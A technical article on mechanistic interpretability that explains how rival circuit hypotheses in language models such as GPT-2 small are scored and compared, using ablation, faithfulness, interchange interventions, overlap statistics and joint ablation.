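# What separate, joint and per-input scores show about two rival circuit hypotheses

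## Circuits, rival hypotheses and the scores they receive

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Researchers in the field often explain a behaviour by proposing a circuit, a subset of the network's components or connections that they think produces it. A circuit hypothesis is a claim about which parts matter for a behaviour and, in stronger versions, what each part computes. Researchers test such a hypothesis by altering the network as it runs, and they usually get a score somewhere between useless and perfect.

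Researchers can often find several circuits for the same behaviour in one network. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five language models and found that circuits with different wiring did the same job. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found two circuits in one model that both solve a task perfectly but share only about 4% of their combined connections. More commonly, two hypotheses both score well but not perfectly. They may then describe overlapping parts of the network, separate routes to the same answer, or mechanisms for different inputs. They may also be incompatible accounts of the same parts, in which case at least one is wrong.

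### The network as a graph

Much of this work uses GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. It is a transformer, a type of network that reads a text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For every token in the text a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which runs through a stack of layers. Each layer holds attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position separately. Every head and every MLP reads the stream and adds its own output to it. Leaving out some normalisation steps, the stream x changes at layer i as follows:

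x(i+1) = x(i) + sum of the head outputs in layer i + MLP output in layer i

Since the stream is a running sum, the input to any part contains the output of every earlier part. The network can therefore be drawn as a graph, with the heads and MLPs as nodes and an edge from each part to every later part that receives its output. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, which gives 144 heads and 12 MLPs. The counts that Chen and colleagues give imply roughly 32,500 edges. A circuit is a subset of this graph, which some researchers specify by its nodes and others by its edges.

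*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the usual test case, indirect object identification. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". One can solve every such sentence by listing the names, removing any that occurs twice, and giving the one that remains. Performance is measured by the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw score that the network assigns to a token before it turns scores into probabilities. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the other. The model gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

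Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads in seven classes. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass this information on and steer later heads away from "John", and name-mover heads then copy "Mary" to the output. The other classes assist or work against the right answer, except for the backup heads, which take over only when the name movers are disabled.

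### Ablation, noising and denoising

Researchers test whether a part matters by ablating it, which means replacing its activation (the numbers it outputs on the current input) with values that carry no information about that input. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the part's average activation over many inputs, and resampling uses its activation on another input.

The choice of replacement value affects what the experiment tests. Zero is arbitrary, and later parts may depend on an earlier part's average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zeros and switched to averages computed over sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but remove the repetition that gives away the answer. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, object to averages too, because an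 average removes natural variation and can push the network outside its normal range of states. In their view, calling a part unimportant means claiming that its output holds no information relevant to the task. Replacing that output with the part's output on a random other input tests this claim directly.

Resampling is more precise when the other input is the first one with a small, deliberate change. Researchers call the original prompt clean and the altered one corrupted. Replacing the second "John" with "Alice" leaves no repeated name in the corrupted sentence, so comparing the two runs identifies the parts of the model that respond to the repetition. Replacing all the names while keeping the pattern identifies the parts that carry the names themselves. The comparison can't detect a part that behaves identically on both prompts, no matter how much the model's output depends on it.

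*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions for such an experiment. In noising, the experimenter runs the network on the clean prompt and overwrites some activations with their values from the corrupted prompt. If performance drops, those activations were necessary. In denoising, the experimenter runs the network on the corrupted prompt and overwrites some activations with their values from the clean prompt. If the right answer returns, those activations were sufficient to restore it.

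Noising and denoising can find different parts of a circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron that turns the combination into "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and the inputs from both words, while denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean activation already reflects clean versions of everything before it. Results also depend on whether the network needs all of its parts, needs any one of them, or adds up their contributions.

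Either direction can apply to the circuit or to everything outside it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list the four combinations:

| Prompt the network runs on | Activations the experimenter overwrites | Expected result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The circuit, with corrupted values | Performance collapses |
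| Corrupted | The circuit, with clean values | Performance returns |
| Clean | Everything else, with corrupted values | Performance survives |
| Corrupted | Everything else, with clean values | Performance stays poor |

### Faithfulness and the complement score

Faithfulness is how closely the network's behaviour is preserved when only the circuit is left intact. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

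faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of performance such as the logit difference, N is the full network, C is the network with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A circuit scores 1 if it matches the full network and 0 if it does no better than total ablation. Wang and colleagues did not subtract the fully ablated baseline. Their circuit fell 0.46 short of the full network's logit difference of 3.56, so it kept 3.10, or 87%. If the fully ablated network had a logit difference of 0.5, the formula would give 2.60 / 3.06, or 85%.

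The complement score is the network's performance after the experimenter removes the circuit. For Chen and colleagues' two nearly disjoint circuits on this same task, the complements chose the right name 46.2% and 45.8% of the time. Guessing gives 50%, so removing either circuit destroyed the ability. The circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96, so removing the first leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's edges in place. The second circuit is perfectly accurate on its own, so the first circuit's low complement score does not show that nothing else in the network could do the task. The score is compatible with two explanations, that the second circuit may need the 96 missing edges or that the rest of the network may interfere with it.

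Two scores are comparable only if experimenters measured them in the same way. Miller and colleagues found that small, reasonable-looking changes in the ablation method often changed faithfulness substantially. The unit of the circuit also matters. Some evaluations keep every outgoing connection of each part in the circuit, while others keep only the connections the search selected. Makou and colleagues found that the first, more lenient method raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

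Researchers also disagree about what faithfulness should reward. Mueller and colleagues note that some researchers look for parts that help performance, while others look for parts with any effect, including harmful ones. GPT-2 small has heads that make the right name less likely. A circuit that leaves them out can outperform the full network and score above 100%, so it looks better than one that includes them.

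### Claims about what a part computes

Ablation tests claims about location. Chan and colleagues note that it is much weaker on content, because it can show that a component is important without showing what information the component processes. Suppose a head is indispensable for the sentence about Mary and John. The head might carry the name "John" or only the fact that the second-named person is the one who appears again, and ablating it would do the same damage in either case.

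To test what information a part carries, an experimenter has to change that information to something specific and check whether the output changes to match. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) set out the theory of such a test, the interchange intervention, in *Causal Abstraction*. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the base, while setting some internal part to the value it takes on another input, the source. The hypothesis is a small algorithm with named variables. The experimenter makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares its output with the network's.

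Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained a version of GPT-2 small to add three numbers X, Y and Z. One hypothesis is that some place in the network holds X + Y and later layers add Z. Suppose the base is 1 + 2 + 3 and the source is 4 + 5 + 9. Under this hypothesis, the swap should change the value at that place from 3 to 9, and the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. A rival hypothesis is that the same place holds Y + Z, in which case the network should answer 1 + 14 = 15. If the swap has no effect, the answer stays at 6.

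Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the hypothesis's prediction:

IIA = (number of base–source pairs for which the two outputs agree) / (number of pairs tested)

If the outputs agree on 140 of 200 pairs, IIA is 70%. When the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy, so only pairs of different inputs provide information about the network's interior.

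Causal scrubbing makes many swaps at once, and only those that the hypothesis implies are harmless. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* illustrates the method with a network that takes three numbers and outputs whether at least one of the first two exceeds 3. Under the hypothesis, part A computes whether the first number exceeds 3, part B does the same for the second, part D combines the two results, and part C is irrelevant. If the input is (5, 6, 7), part A may receive its activation from (8, 0, 4), since the first number exceeds 3 in both. Part B may not, since 6 exceeds 3 and 0 does not. Part C may receive its activation from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output, choosing at random among the permitted replacements at each step, and then measures how well the network performs with those replacements.

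The score is loss recovered. Loss measures prediction error, so lower is better, and the random baseline is the loss after someone shuffles the right answers among the inputs:

loss recovered = (L(shuffled) − L(scrubbed)) / (L(shuffled) − L(model))

With a loss of 0.5 for the untouched network, 2.0 for the shuffled baseline and 0.95 after scrubbing, loss recovered is 1.05 / 1.5, or 70%.

Loss recovered tends to fall as a hypothesis becomes more detailed. Redwood Research tested a hypothesis about a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. The hypothesis started with a claim about which three heads pass the important information to the output, and two further claims described how those heads get their information. Loss recovered was 88% with one of the further claims added, 84% with the other, and 72% with both. Each additional claim allows more swaps, and each swap is another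 chance for the hypothesis to fail. Ranking two rivals by loss recovered can therefore favor a vague hypothesis over a detailed one that is closer to the truth.

### Why the scores come in degrees

In principle, a content hypothesis could be exactly right, meaning that its algorithm matches the network under every corresponding intervention. Geiger and colleagues call this an exact causal abstraction, and its IIA would be 100% on any set of swaps. A hypothesis either meets this standard or fails it, and an informative hypothesis about a trained network almost always fails. The adding model of Pîslar and colleagues gave perfect answers, yet in most of its middle layers each hypothesis about partial sums was only partly accurate. The version with X + Y did better than the other two pairings. Only the hypothesis that the complete sum is represented somewhere was perfectly accurate at every layer,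 and it explains almost nothing about how the network adds.

Geiger and colleagues therefore also define approximate abstraction, in which the investigator picks a measure of similarity between outputs, a distribution of interventions to sample from, and a statistic, such as the average, to summarise the results. Changing any of these choices can change the score for the same hypothesis and network.

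The meaning of a 70% score depends on the metric and the task. As an IIA on a task with two candidate names, it is modest, because guessing would reach 50%. On sums of three numbers between 1 and 10, which have 28 possible totals, it is far above chance. A faithfulness of 70% is a proportion of a logit difference, not a success rate. Chan and colleagues warn that loss recovered can be negative or exceed 100% and is not very meaningful as a fraction. Some months after publication, one of the researchers behind the method commented, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95%, but for lower scores he thought the first step was to work out how valuable a partly correct explanation is.

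### Four ways to score 70% twice

A hypothetical network has a logit difference of 10 on the Mary-and-John task, which falls to 0 when everything is ablated. Circuits A and B each preserve a difference of 7 when the rest of the network is ablated, so both have a faithfulness of 70%.

A and B may share parts. Suppose a common group of heads supplies 6 of the 10 units, A adds one head worth 1 unit, and B adds a different head worth 1 unit. The remaining 2 units come from elsewhere in the network. A and B are then mostly the same circuit, and the second score adds little information to the first.

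The same scores would appear if A and B were redundant pathways with no shared parts. Each delivers 7 units, and the two together still deliver 7 because the later layers use whichever signal arrives. Parts outside both circuits supply the other 3. Ablating A doesn't lower the total in this network, but lowers it by 7 units in the network with shared parts. Wang and colleagues use a toy case of this kind, with two identical circuits in parallel, to argue that faithfulness is not enough, because a researcher who finds only one gets an excellent score but an incomplete account.

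A split in which each circuit handles different inputs is harder to spot, because averaging the scores hides it. Half of the test sentences might name the indirect object first ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave") and half name it second ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave"). Suppose A preserves all 10 units on the sentences with Mary first and only 4 on the rest, and B does the opposite. Both average 7, although each explains one half of the data completely and the other half poorly.

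Two circuits can both be sufficient, so two claims of sufficiency never conflict. Claims that only certain parts matter can conflict, and so can claims about what information the parts carry. For example, suppose that under one hypothesis the S-inhibition heads carry only the position of the repeated name, and under the other they carry only the name itself. Take the base sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and replace the heads' activations with those from a source sentence that is identical except that it opens with "When John and Mary". In the source sentence, John is still the repeated name, but he now comes first. If the heads carry position, the swap steers the network away from Mary, the first person named in the base sentence, and the answer becomes "John". If they carry the name, the answer remains "Mary".

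Other sources do not distinguish the two hypotheses. When Mary is both the first-named and the repeated person in the source, both hypotheses predict "John". Suppose the predictions coincide on 50 of 100 swaps and differ on the other 50. The network's output matches the shared prediction on 45 of the first 50 swaps. On the other 50, it matches one hypothesis 25 times and the other 25 times. Both hypotheses then have an IIA of 70%, although they cannot both be true as stated.

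Wang and colleagues separated the two signals experimentally and found that the real S-inhibition heads transmit both, with position having the larger effect. This contradicts both hypotheses, since each claims that the heads transmit only one signal.

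## Measuring whether two circuits share components

When two circuits both score 70%, the easiest possibility to check is that they are mostly the same circuit. That means counting the parts they share, and researchers usually report the count as intersection over union (IoU), also known as the Jaccard index:

IoU(A, B) = (number of parts in both A and B) / (number of parts in at least one of them)

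Intersection over union (IoU) is 0% for circuits with nothing in common and 100% for identical ones. It depends on the circuits' sizes as well as how much they overlap. If a circuit of 1,000 edges contains every edge of a 100-edge circuit, their IoU is only 10%. Some researchers therefore also report recall, the share of one circuit's parts that the other contains. In this example, recall is 100% for the smaller circuit's edges and 10% for the larger circuit's edges.

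### The overlap of two random circuits

Even random circuits share some parts. Suppose a network has N edges, and someone picks a of them at random for circuit A and b of them for circuit B. Each edge in A has a probability of b/N of being in B too, so the expected number of shared edges is ab/N. This gives

chance IoU ≈ (ab/N) / (a + b − ab/N)

If both circuits contain the same fraction p of the network, the formula reduces to p / (2 − p). Two random circuits that each contain 4% of the edges have an IoU of about 2%, while two that each contain 70% of the nodes have an IoU of about 54%. An IoU of 50% would therefore be far above chance for circuits of the first size and slightly below chance for circuits of the second.

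*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses the same idea as a significance test. The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability that two randomly drawn circuits share any given number of components. Adding the probabilities for the observed number and all larger numbers gives the probability of an overlap at least this large by chance.

The two circuits that Chen and colleagues found for the Mary-and-John task have 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and they share 96 edges. Two circuits of these sizes drawn at random from GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges would share about 46 (1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491), for an IoU of 1.9%. Their actual IoU is 96 / 2,351, or 4.1%, which is about twice the chance value, though Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. The number of shared edges in random draws has a standard deviation of 6.5, so 96 is more than seven standard deviations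 above the expected 46. The overlap is still small in absolute terms, since over 90% of each circuit's edges are missing from the other.

The same two circuits appear to agree more on nodes, with a node IoU of 64.2%, but random choice would already give about 54% because one circuit uses 67.7% of the network's nodes and the other uses 73.0%. Chen and colleagues' search limited the number of edges but not the number of nodes, so each circuit includes most of the nodes, and the two differ mainly in how they connect them.

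### Choosing a baseline

The formula above treats every edge as equally likely to enter a circuit, but a working circuit needs an unbroken path from input to output, and some edges lie on many more useful paths than others. Chen and colleagues found that their circuits agreed more in the early layers and shared very few edges in the middle and late ones. If two searches favor the same region, their circuits will tend to overlap more even if the searches agree on nothing else. Suppose both circuits took half of their edges from the same tenth of the network. Random choice within that tenth would produce about 115 shared edges, and random choice elsewhere would add another 13. The observed overlap of 96 would then be below the 128 expected by chance.

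The type of component can matter even more. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, from addition to science questions, in five language models. One of them, Google's Gemma 2 2B, has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks. With the study's main search method and settings, a task's circuit in this model had about 23 components, nearly all of them MLP blocks, and the circuits for two different tasks shared about 20. If every component were equally likely to appear, two circuits of this size would share about 2 components by chance (23 × 23 / 234). If only MLP blocks could appear, they would share about 20 (23 × 23 / 26). The observed overlap is about ten times the first value but about equal to the second, so almost all of it comes from the search's preference for MLP blocks.

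Both baselines are valid. The uniform baseline tests whether two circuits have anything in common, including a general preference for certain layers or component types. The matched baseline tests whether they share more specific components than that preference would explain. It is usually more useful for comparing two rival hypotheses, because most people would not count heavy use of MLPs in both circuits as agreement about a mechanism.

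There is a further complication with the 4.1% figure, which is that Chen and colleagues designed the search to avoid overlap. Their method assigns each edge an adjustable score and converts it into a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how strongly the search favours keeping the edge. After finding one circuit, they start a new search with an added penalty:

overlap penalty = (sum of these numbers over the edges of the earlier circuit) / (number of edges in the network)

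The search now penalizes reusing an edge. This penalty is balanced against the other objectives, which are getting the task right, using few edges, and leaving a complement that can't do the task. This is a sensible way to find out whether very different circuits exist, but it does not estimate how different two circuits would be without this penalty.

Chen and colleagues also ran the search without the penalty, changing only the random starting point, and the overlap was much larger:

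| Pair of circuits for the Mary-and-John task | Edges in each | Shared edges | Expected from uniform chance | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The widely different pair, with penalty | 1,158 and 1,289 | 96 | 46 | 4.1% |
| First two of 20 runs, with penalty | 918 and 949 | 213 | 27 | 12.9% |
| First two of 20 runs, without penalty | 897 and 971 | 292 | 27 | 18.5% |

The unpenalised pair shares about eleven times as many edges as expected if edges were chosen uniformly at random. Even with the penalty, the first two runs of the longer series share eight times as many as expected by chance, so the 4.1% pair is not typical of penalised searches either. In the other eight tests, on grammar and Python code, pairs found with the penalty also overlapped less, with IoUs of 5.1% to 11.0%, compared with 19.7% to 26.4% for pairs found without it.

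### What twenty circuits have in common

Chen and colleagues then repeated the penalised search until they had 20 circuits for the Mary-and-John task. The circuits averaged 929 edges and had nearly perfect accuracy. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, while 7,382 appeared in at least one, a ratio of 0.15%. Without the penalty, 20 edges appeared in every circuit and 6,560 in at least one, a ratio of 0.30%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the circuits share negligible structure and do not converge on a common core.

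The ratio of intersection to union is a strict measure, though, because each additional run can only shrink the intersection and enlarge the union. If 500 edges each had a 90% chance of appearing in any given run, we would expect only about 61 of them to appear in all 20 runs, even though any two circuits would share most of their edges.

A comparison with chance also supports the opposite conclusion. An average circuit contains 2.86% of the network's edges. If the 20 circuits were independent random draws, a given edge would appear in all of them with probability 0.0286²⁰, and the expected number of such edges in the whole network would be less than 10⁻²⁵. The actual number was 11. Together, 20 random circuits of this size would cover about 14,300 edges, roughly twice as many as the real ones did. The number of edges common to all runs fell to 11 at the sixteenth run and stayed there for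 the last four, despite the penalty on reuse.

When Chen and colleagues kept a core of 11 edges from such an intersection and set everything else to zero, the model still preferred the right name in over 90% of sentences. Their word "negligible" fits the wiring, since the 11 edges are about 1% of an average circuit, but it is hard to reconcile with this result if it refers to function. Accuracy is a lenient measure, though, because it counts a sentence as correct however slightly the model prefers "Mary" to "John", so the remaining edges may still supply much of the logit difference. Chen and colleagues make a better argument against an essential core when they cut it down to three edges and show that removing any one of them barely harms the full model.

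### Overlap depends on the search

The method that produces the circuits can change their overlap as much as the network does. ACDC, an automated search, works backwards from the output and drops each edge whose removal changes the model's predictions by less than a set threshold. It examines the heads within a layer in an arbitrary order. Chen and colleagues varied this order and kept the threshold fixed. When they replaced the removed edges' values with values from a corrupted prompt, the circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 edges were common to all of them. When they used zeros, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, with 302 in common. Zero ablation therefore gave more common edges, but they made up only 14% of an average circuit, compared with 49% for corrupted-prompt values.

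The overlap between circuits also depends on the target of the search. Edge Pruning learns by gradient descent which edges to keep. Its original version tries to match the full model's probabilities for every word in the vocabulary, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. With this target, the least similar pair of circuits for the Mary-and-John task had an IoU of 0.340. Chen and colleagues then changed the target so that only the task's answer counted, and the lowest IoU fell to 0.064. Accuracy rose slightly, from 97.0% to 98.7%, and the circuits shrank from 499 edges to 320. Matching the whole vocabulary probably forces the search to keep many edges that have little to do with choosing between two names, and these edges make the circuits look stable, though we learn little about the task from that stability.

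Li and Subramani compared two methods for finding circuits. Hanna and colleagues' edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) uses gradients to estimate how much corrupting each part would change the output, without running the network once per part. Relevance patching (RelP) makes a similar estimate with modified rules for passing gradients back through the network. For the same task in the same model, the two methods' circuits had an average IoU of 0.23. Circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56. So if two research groups use different methods and find circuits that barely overlap, the methods alone may explain it.

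The choice of unit has an even larger effect. Li and Subramani extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task, taking the top 10% of units by estimated importance. They defined the task's circuit as the units that appeared for at least half of the examples, then measured how much of a typical example's circuit it covered. Median coverage was 88.6% under EAP-IG and 78.4% under RelP when the units were heads and MLP blocks, but 3.9% and 4.5% when they were individual MLP neurons. The same model on the same task can therefore appear to use one stable circuit or a different one for nearly every input, depending on the unit. Even 3.9% is above chance, since almost no neuron would appear in half of the examples under random selection, but it is too little to describe how the model does the task in general.

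### Scoring one task's circuit on another task

IoU gives every component the same weight, even though some matter more than others. Hanna and colleagues therefore proposed a functional comparison called cross-task faithfulness. The experimenter takes the circuit found for one task and measures its faithfulness on another task's inputs, giving all edges outside the circuit values from corrupted versions of those inputs. If the model uses the same mechanism for both tasks, each circuit should also be faithful on the other task.

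For each of nine tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues tested the smallest circuit they had found with a faithfulness of at least 85%. Overlap predicted cross-task faithfulness well, with a correlation of 0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges. Much of this correlation came from pairs of circuits with almost no common parts, which rarely work on each other's tasks. Overlap was a poor predictor in the middle range. For example, one task asks for the category of a thing ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems"), and another asks for a country ("Tirana, the capital of" should lead to "Albania"). Their circuits have a node IoU of 0.58. On a scale where a task's own circuit scores 1, the category circuit scored 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. Two circuits for comparing numbers had a similar node IoU, 0.64, and each worked well on the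 other's task.

No symmetric measure can reproduce a result like 0.61 one way and 0.2 the other. The category circuit was much larger than the others, which probably helped it work on several tasks. Hanna and colleagues also tried recall because it takes size into account. Recall captured the breadth of the category circuit but wrongly suggested other similarities, for example between naming categories and comparing numbers.

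The two measures can also disagree about circuits for a single task. Hanna and colleagues tested a circuit that an older, gradient-based search had found for the Mary-and-John task. It contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-built circuit, but its faithfulness was 0%. A circuit can have the right nodes and still fail because connections between them are missing, and a single missing connection can be enough. In Hanna and colleagues' experiments, the edge from the input to the first MLP was often crucial, and on a subject–verb agreement task the older search missed it even in circuits of several hundred edges. Omitting one edge from a circuit that size would barely change its IoU.

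Two rival circuits found on the same task already have faithfulness scores there, so this kind of scoring adds nothing on that task. Running both on a related task is more useful. If one stays faithful and the other doesn't, they differ in some way that matters to the model's behaviour, whatever their IoU.

Li and Subramani removed circuits instead of isolating them. For each task, they measured how far accuracy fell when they ablated the task's own circuit, then subtracted the average fall when they ablated the circuits of the other five tasks. With EAP-IG circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, the difference was 0.7 percentage points, so removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own. With circuits made of neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP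 blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks do general work that every task needs, such as storing knowledge or converting words into a usable form. Two hypotheses that share such blocks may have nothing else in common.

### Arithmetic and language circuits

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, used both IoU and cross-task faithfulness to study a question from neuroscience, whether language and arithmetic use separate machinery. They built ten tasks and extracted circuits in five models with EAP-IG, keeping the highest-scoring 2.5% of edges. Some tasks had the same content in different forms, such as "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three". Others had the same input but a different goal, such as spelling out a sum instead of solving it. They also designed an arithmetic parsing task and a linguistic one to be as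 similar as possible. The arithmetic task asks which part of a sum to calculate first, and the linguistic task asks for the main word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence.

IoU was low for most pairs of tasks, though higher for the two forms of arithmetic. Faithfulness separated the tasks more clearly. These are some of the scores for the model Qwen3-8B, where 0 is the score on corrupted input and 1 is the full model's score:

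| Circuit found for | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Parsing sums | Parsing sentences | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Parsing sums | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Parsing sentences | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 1.13 |

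The circuits for sums written in digits and in words are almost interchangeable, so the form of the input matters little. The two parsing circuits do poorly on each other's tasks. Kisako and colleagues conclude from results like these that arithmetic and language circuits are largely separate.

The arithmetic circuits score close to zero on agreement and sentence parsing, but the agreement circuit scores 0.24 on sums, which is 40% of the arithmetic circuit's own score. This could reflect shared components, or it could be what almost any circuit of that size would score. Testing random circuits of the same size, matched by layer and component type, would help distinguish these explanations, just as a chance baseline does for IoU.

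Circuit size also affects transfer. In the main experiments, the circuits for spelling out sums could also solve them to some extent. This ability declined when Kisako and colleagues switched to the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.85 on its own task. The original circuits had probably included edges that spelling did not need. The broad separation between arithmetic and language remained.

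In their charts, Kisako and colleagues divide each score by the score of the task's own circuit. This makes tasks easier to compare but can make weak circuits look strong. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for parsing sums scores only 0.24 on its own task. The circuit for naming categories scores 0.26 on that task, which becomes 108% after the division. Kisako and colleagues warn about this effect and list the undivided scores. They also caution against treating a low IoU as proof of independence, because a few shared edges may account for much of the performance on several tasks.

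## Removing two circuits separately and together

Overlap scores show whether two circuits share parts, but not whether either could do the other's work. Two circuits with no shared parts may be backups for each other, or each may need the other to work. Researchers can test this with joint ablation, in which they remove each hypothesized circuit's parts separately and then together, and compare the damage.

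### The four conditions

The experimenter measures performance, m, four times: with nothing removed, with circuit A removed, with circuit B removed, and with both removed. The damage from a removal is the drop in m from the intact network. The interaction term is the damage from the joint removal minus the sum of the two separate damages, which works out as

interaction = m(A removed) + m(B removed) − m(nothing removed) − m(both removed)

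Suppose the intact network scores 100 and removing both circuits always takes it down to 30:

| Relation between A and B | A removed | B removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 98 | 97 | 30 | +65 |
| Jointly necessary | 30 | 30 | 30 | −70 |
| Additive | 70 | 60 | 30 | 0 |

In the redundant case, removing the circuits separately does 2 and 3 points of damage, but removing both does 70, because each circuit compensates for the loss of the other. If the circuits were unrelated, removing both would do only 5. When the circuits are jointly necessary, removing either one does all the damage, and removing the second adds none. In the additive case, the separate damages of 30 and 40 add up to 70 when both circuits are removed.

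The separate scores of 98 and 97 are not enough to identify redundancy, because they would also fit two circuits that barely matter to the task. In that case, removing both would leave about 95.

The heads GPT-2 small uses for the Mary-and-John task provide real examples of both positive and negative interactions. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three main name-mover heads together with their backups, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured the interaction between each of the four S-inhibition heads and each of the nine earlier heads that help detect the repeated name. All 36 values were negative, from −0.004 to −0.503 in logit difference. The S-inhibition heads pass on what the earlier heads supply, so removing either head in a pair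 leaves the other with less to contribute.

Some papers use the word "redundancy" for the opposite sign. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) reports removing attention heads and MLP neurons from medical language models. In one model, AlphaMed-8B, the joint damage was 1.806 less than the sum of the separate damages, and the paper calls this redundancy. The word makes sense if it means that the second removal repeats damage the first has already done. But a shortfall doesn't show that either part could replace the other, and a simple chain would also produce one.

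The same paper divides the interaction by the sum of the separate damages and warns that this ratio is unstable. The ratio is least stable for redundant circuits, whose separate damages are close to zero. With separate damages of 2 and 3 and a joint damage of 70, the ratio is 13. With separate damages of 0.1 each and the same joint damage, it is 349, although the relation between the circuits has hardly changed. Reporting all four scores is safer.

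The interaction also combines the noise of four scores. If their errors are independent and equally large, its standard error is twice that of a single score. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, reduce this noise by using the same random replacement values in all four conditions, so that much of the error cancels. This works if scores from conditions that differ in one circuit vary together more closely than scores from conditions that differ in both.

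### Circuits that share parts

Overlap between circuits also makes the interaction negative. Suppose a shared group of heads contributes 60 points of a full score of 100, A and B each have one further head worth 5 points, and all contributions add. Removing A leaves 35, removing B leaves 35, and removing both leaves 30. The interaction is 35 + 35 − 100 − 30 = −60 because each separate removal includes the shared group, so adding the two drops counts its 60 points twice. This result can be mistaken for joint necessity.

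The remedy is to split the two circuits into A-only parts, shared parts and B-only parts. For any network and any measure of performance,

interaction(A, B) = interaction(A-only, B-only, once the shared parts are gone) − damage(shared parts)

In the example, the first term on the right is 0 and the second is 60. Separating the two terms takes one more measurement, with only the shared parts removed.

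That still doesn't show how the A-only and B-only parts relate while the shared parts are working. Suppose they are two routes into one shared head, either route is enough, and removing the head lowers the score from 100 to 30. Removing A, B or both removes the head, so all three scores are 30 and the interaction is −70. Removing just the A-only parts or just the B-only parts leaves the score at 100, but removing both groups lowers it to 30, so their interaction is +70. The unsplit experiment would therefore indicate joint necessity even though the two routes are fully redundant. A full comparison requires eight conditions, one for each combination of A-only, B-only and shared parts kept or removed.

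This matters for the two nearly disjoint circuits of Chen and colleagues, whose complements both scored about 46%. The two losses already sum to more than 100 points, so the interaction must be negative whatever removing both circuits would do. A more useful experiment would separately remove the 96 shared edges, the edges found only in the first circuit, and those found only in the second. If removing the shared edges destroyed the ability and the other two removals had little effect, the shared edges would explain both low complement scores.

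### Restoring parts instead of removing them

An experimenter can also start with both circuits removed and put them back. In the redundant case, restoring A alone raises the score from 30 to 97, restoring B alone raises it to 98, and restoring both raises it to 100. The separate gains are 67 and 68, so the joint gain of 70 is 65 less than their sum. In the jointly necessary case, restoring one circuit gains nothing and restoring both gains 70. In each case, the interaction is the same size as under removal but has the opposite sign. Redundant circuits therefore look unimportant when removed one at a time and very important when restored one at a time, while jointly necessary circuits show the opposite pattern.

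The mirror image is exact only if the rest of the network is in the same state both times. Denoising breaks this condition because the rest of the network runs on the corrupted prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that, for a single part, the noising effect minus the denoising effect is an interaction between that part and everything that carries information around it. They report the largest gap for name-mover head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero). Restoring it raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head did. Corrupting it lowered the difference by only 0.294, which ranked it twelfth. The interaction is 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281.

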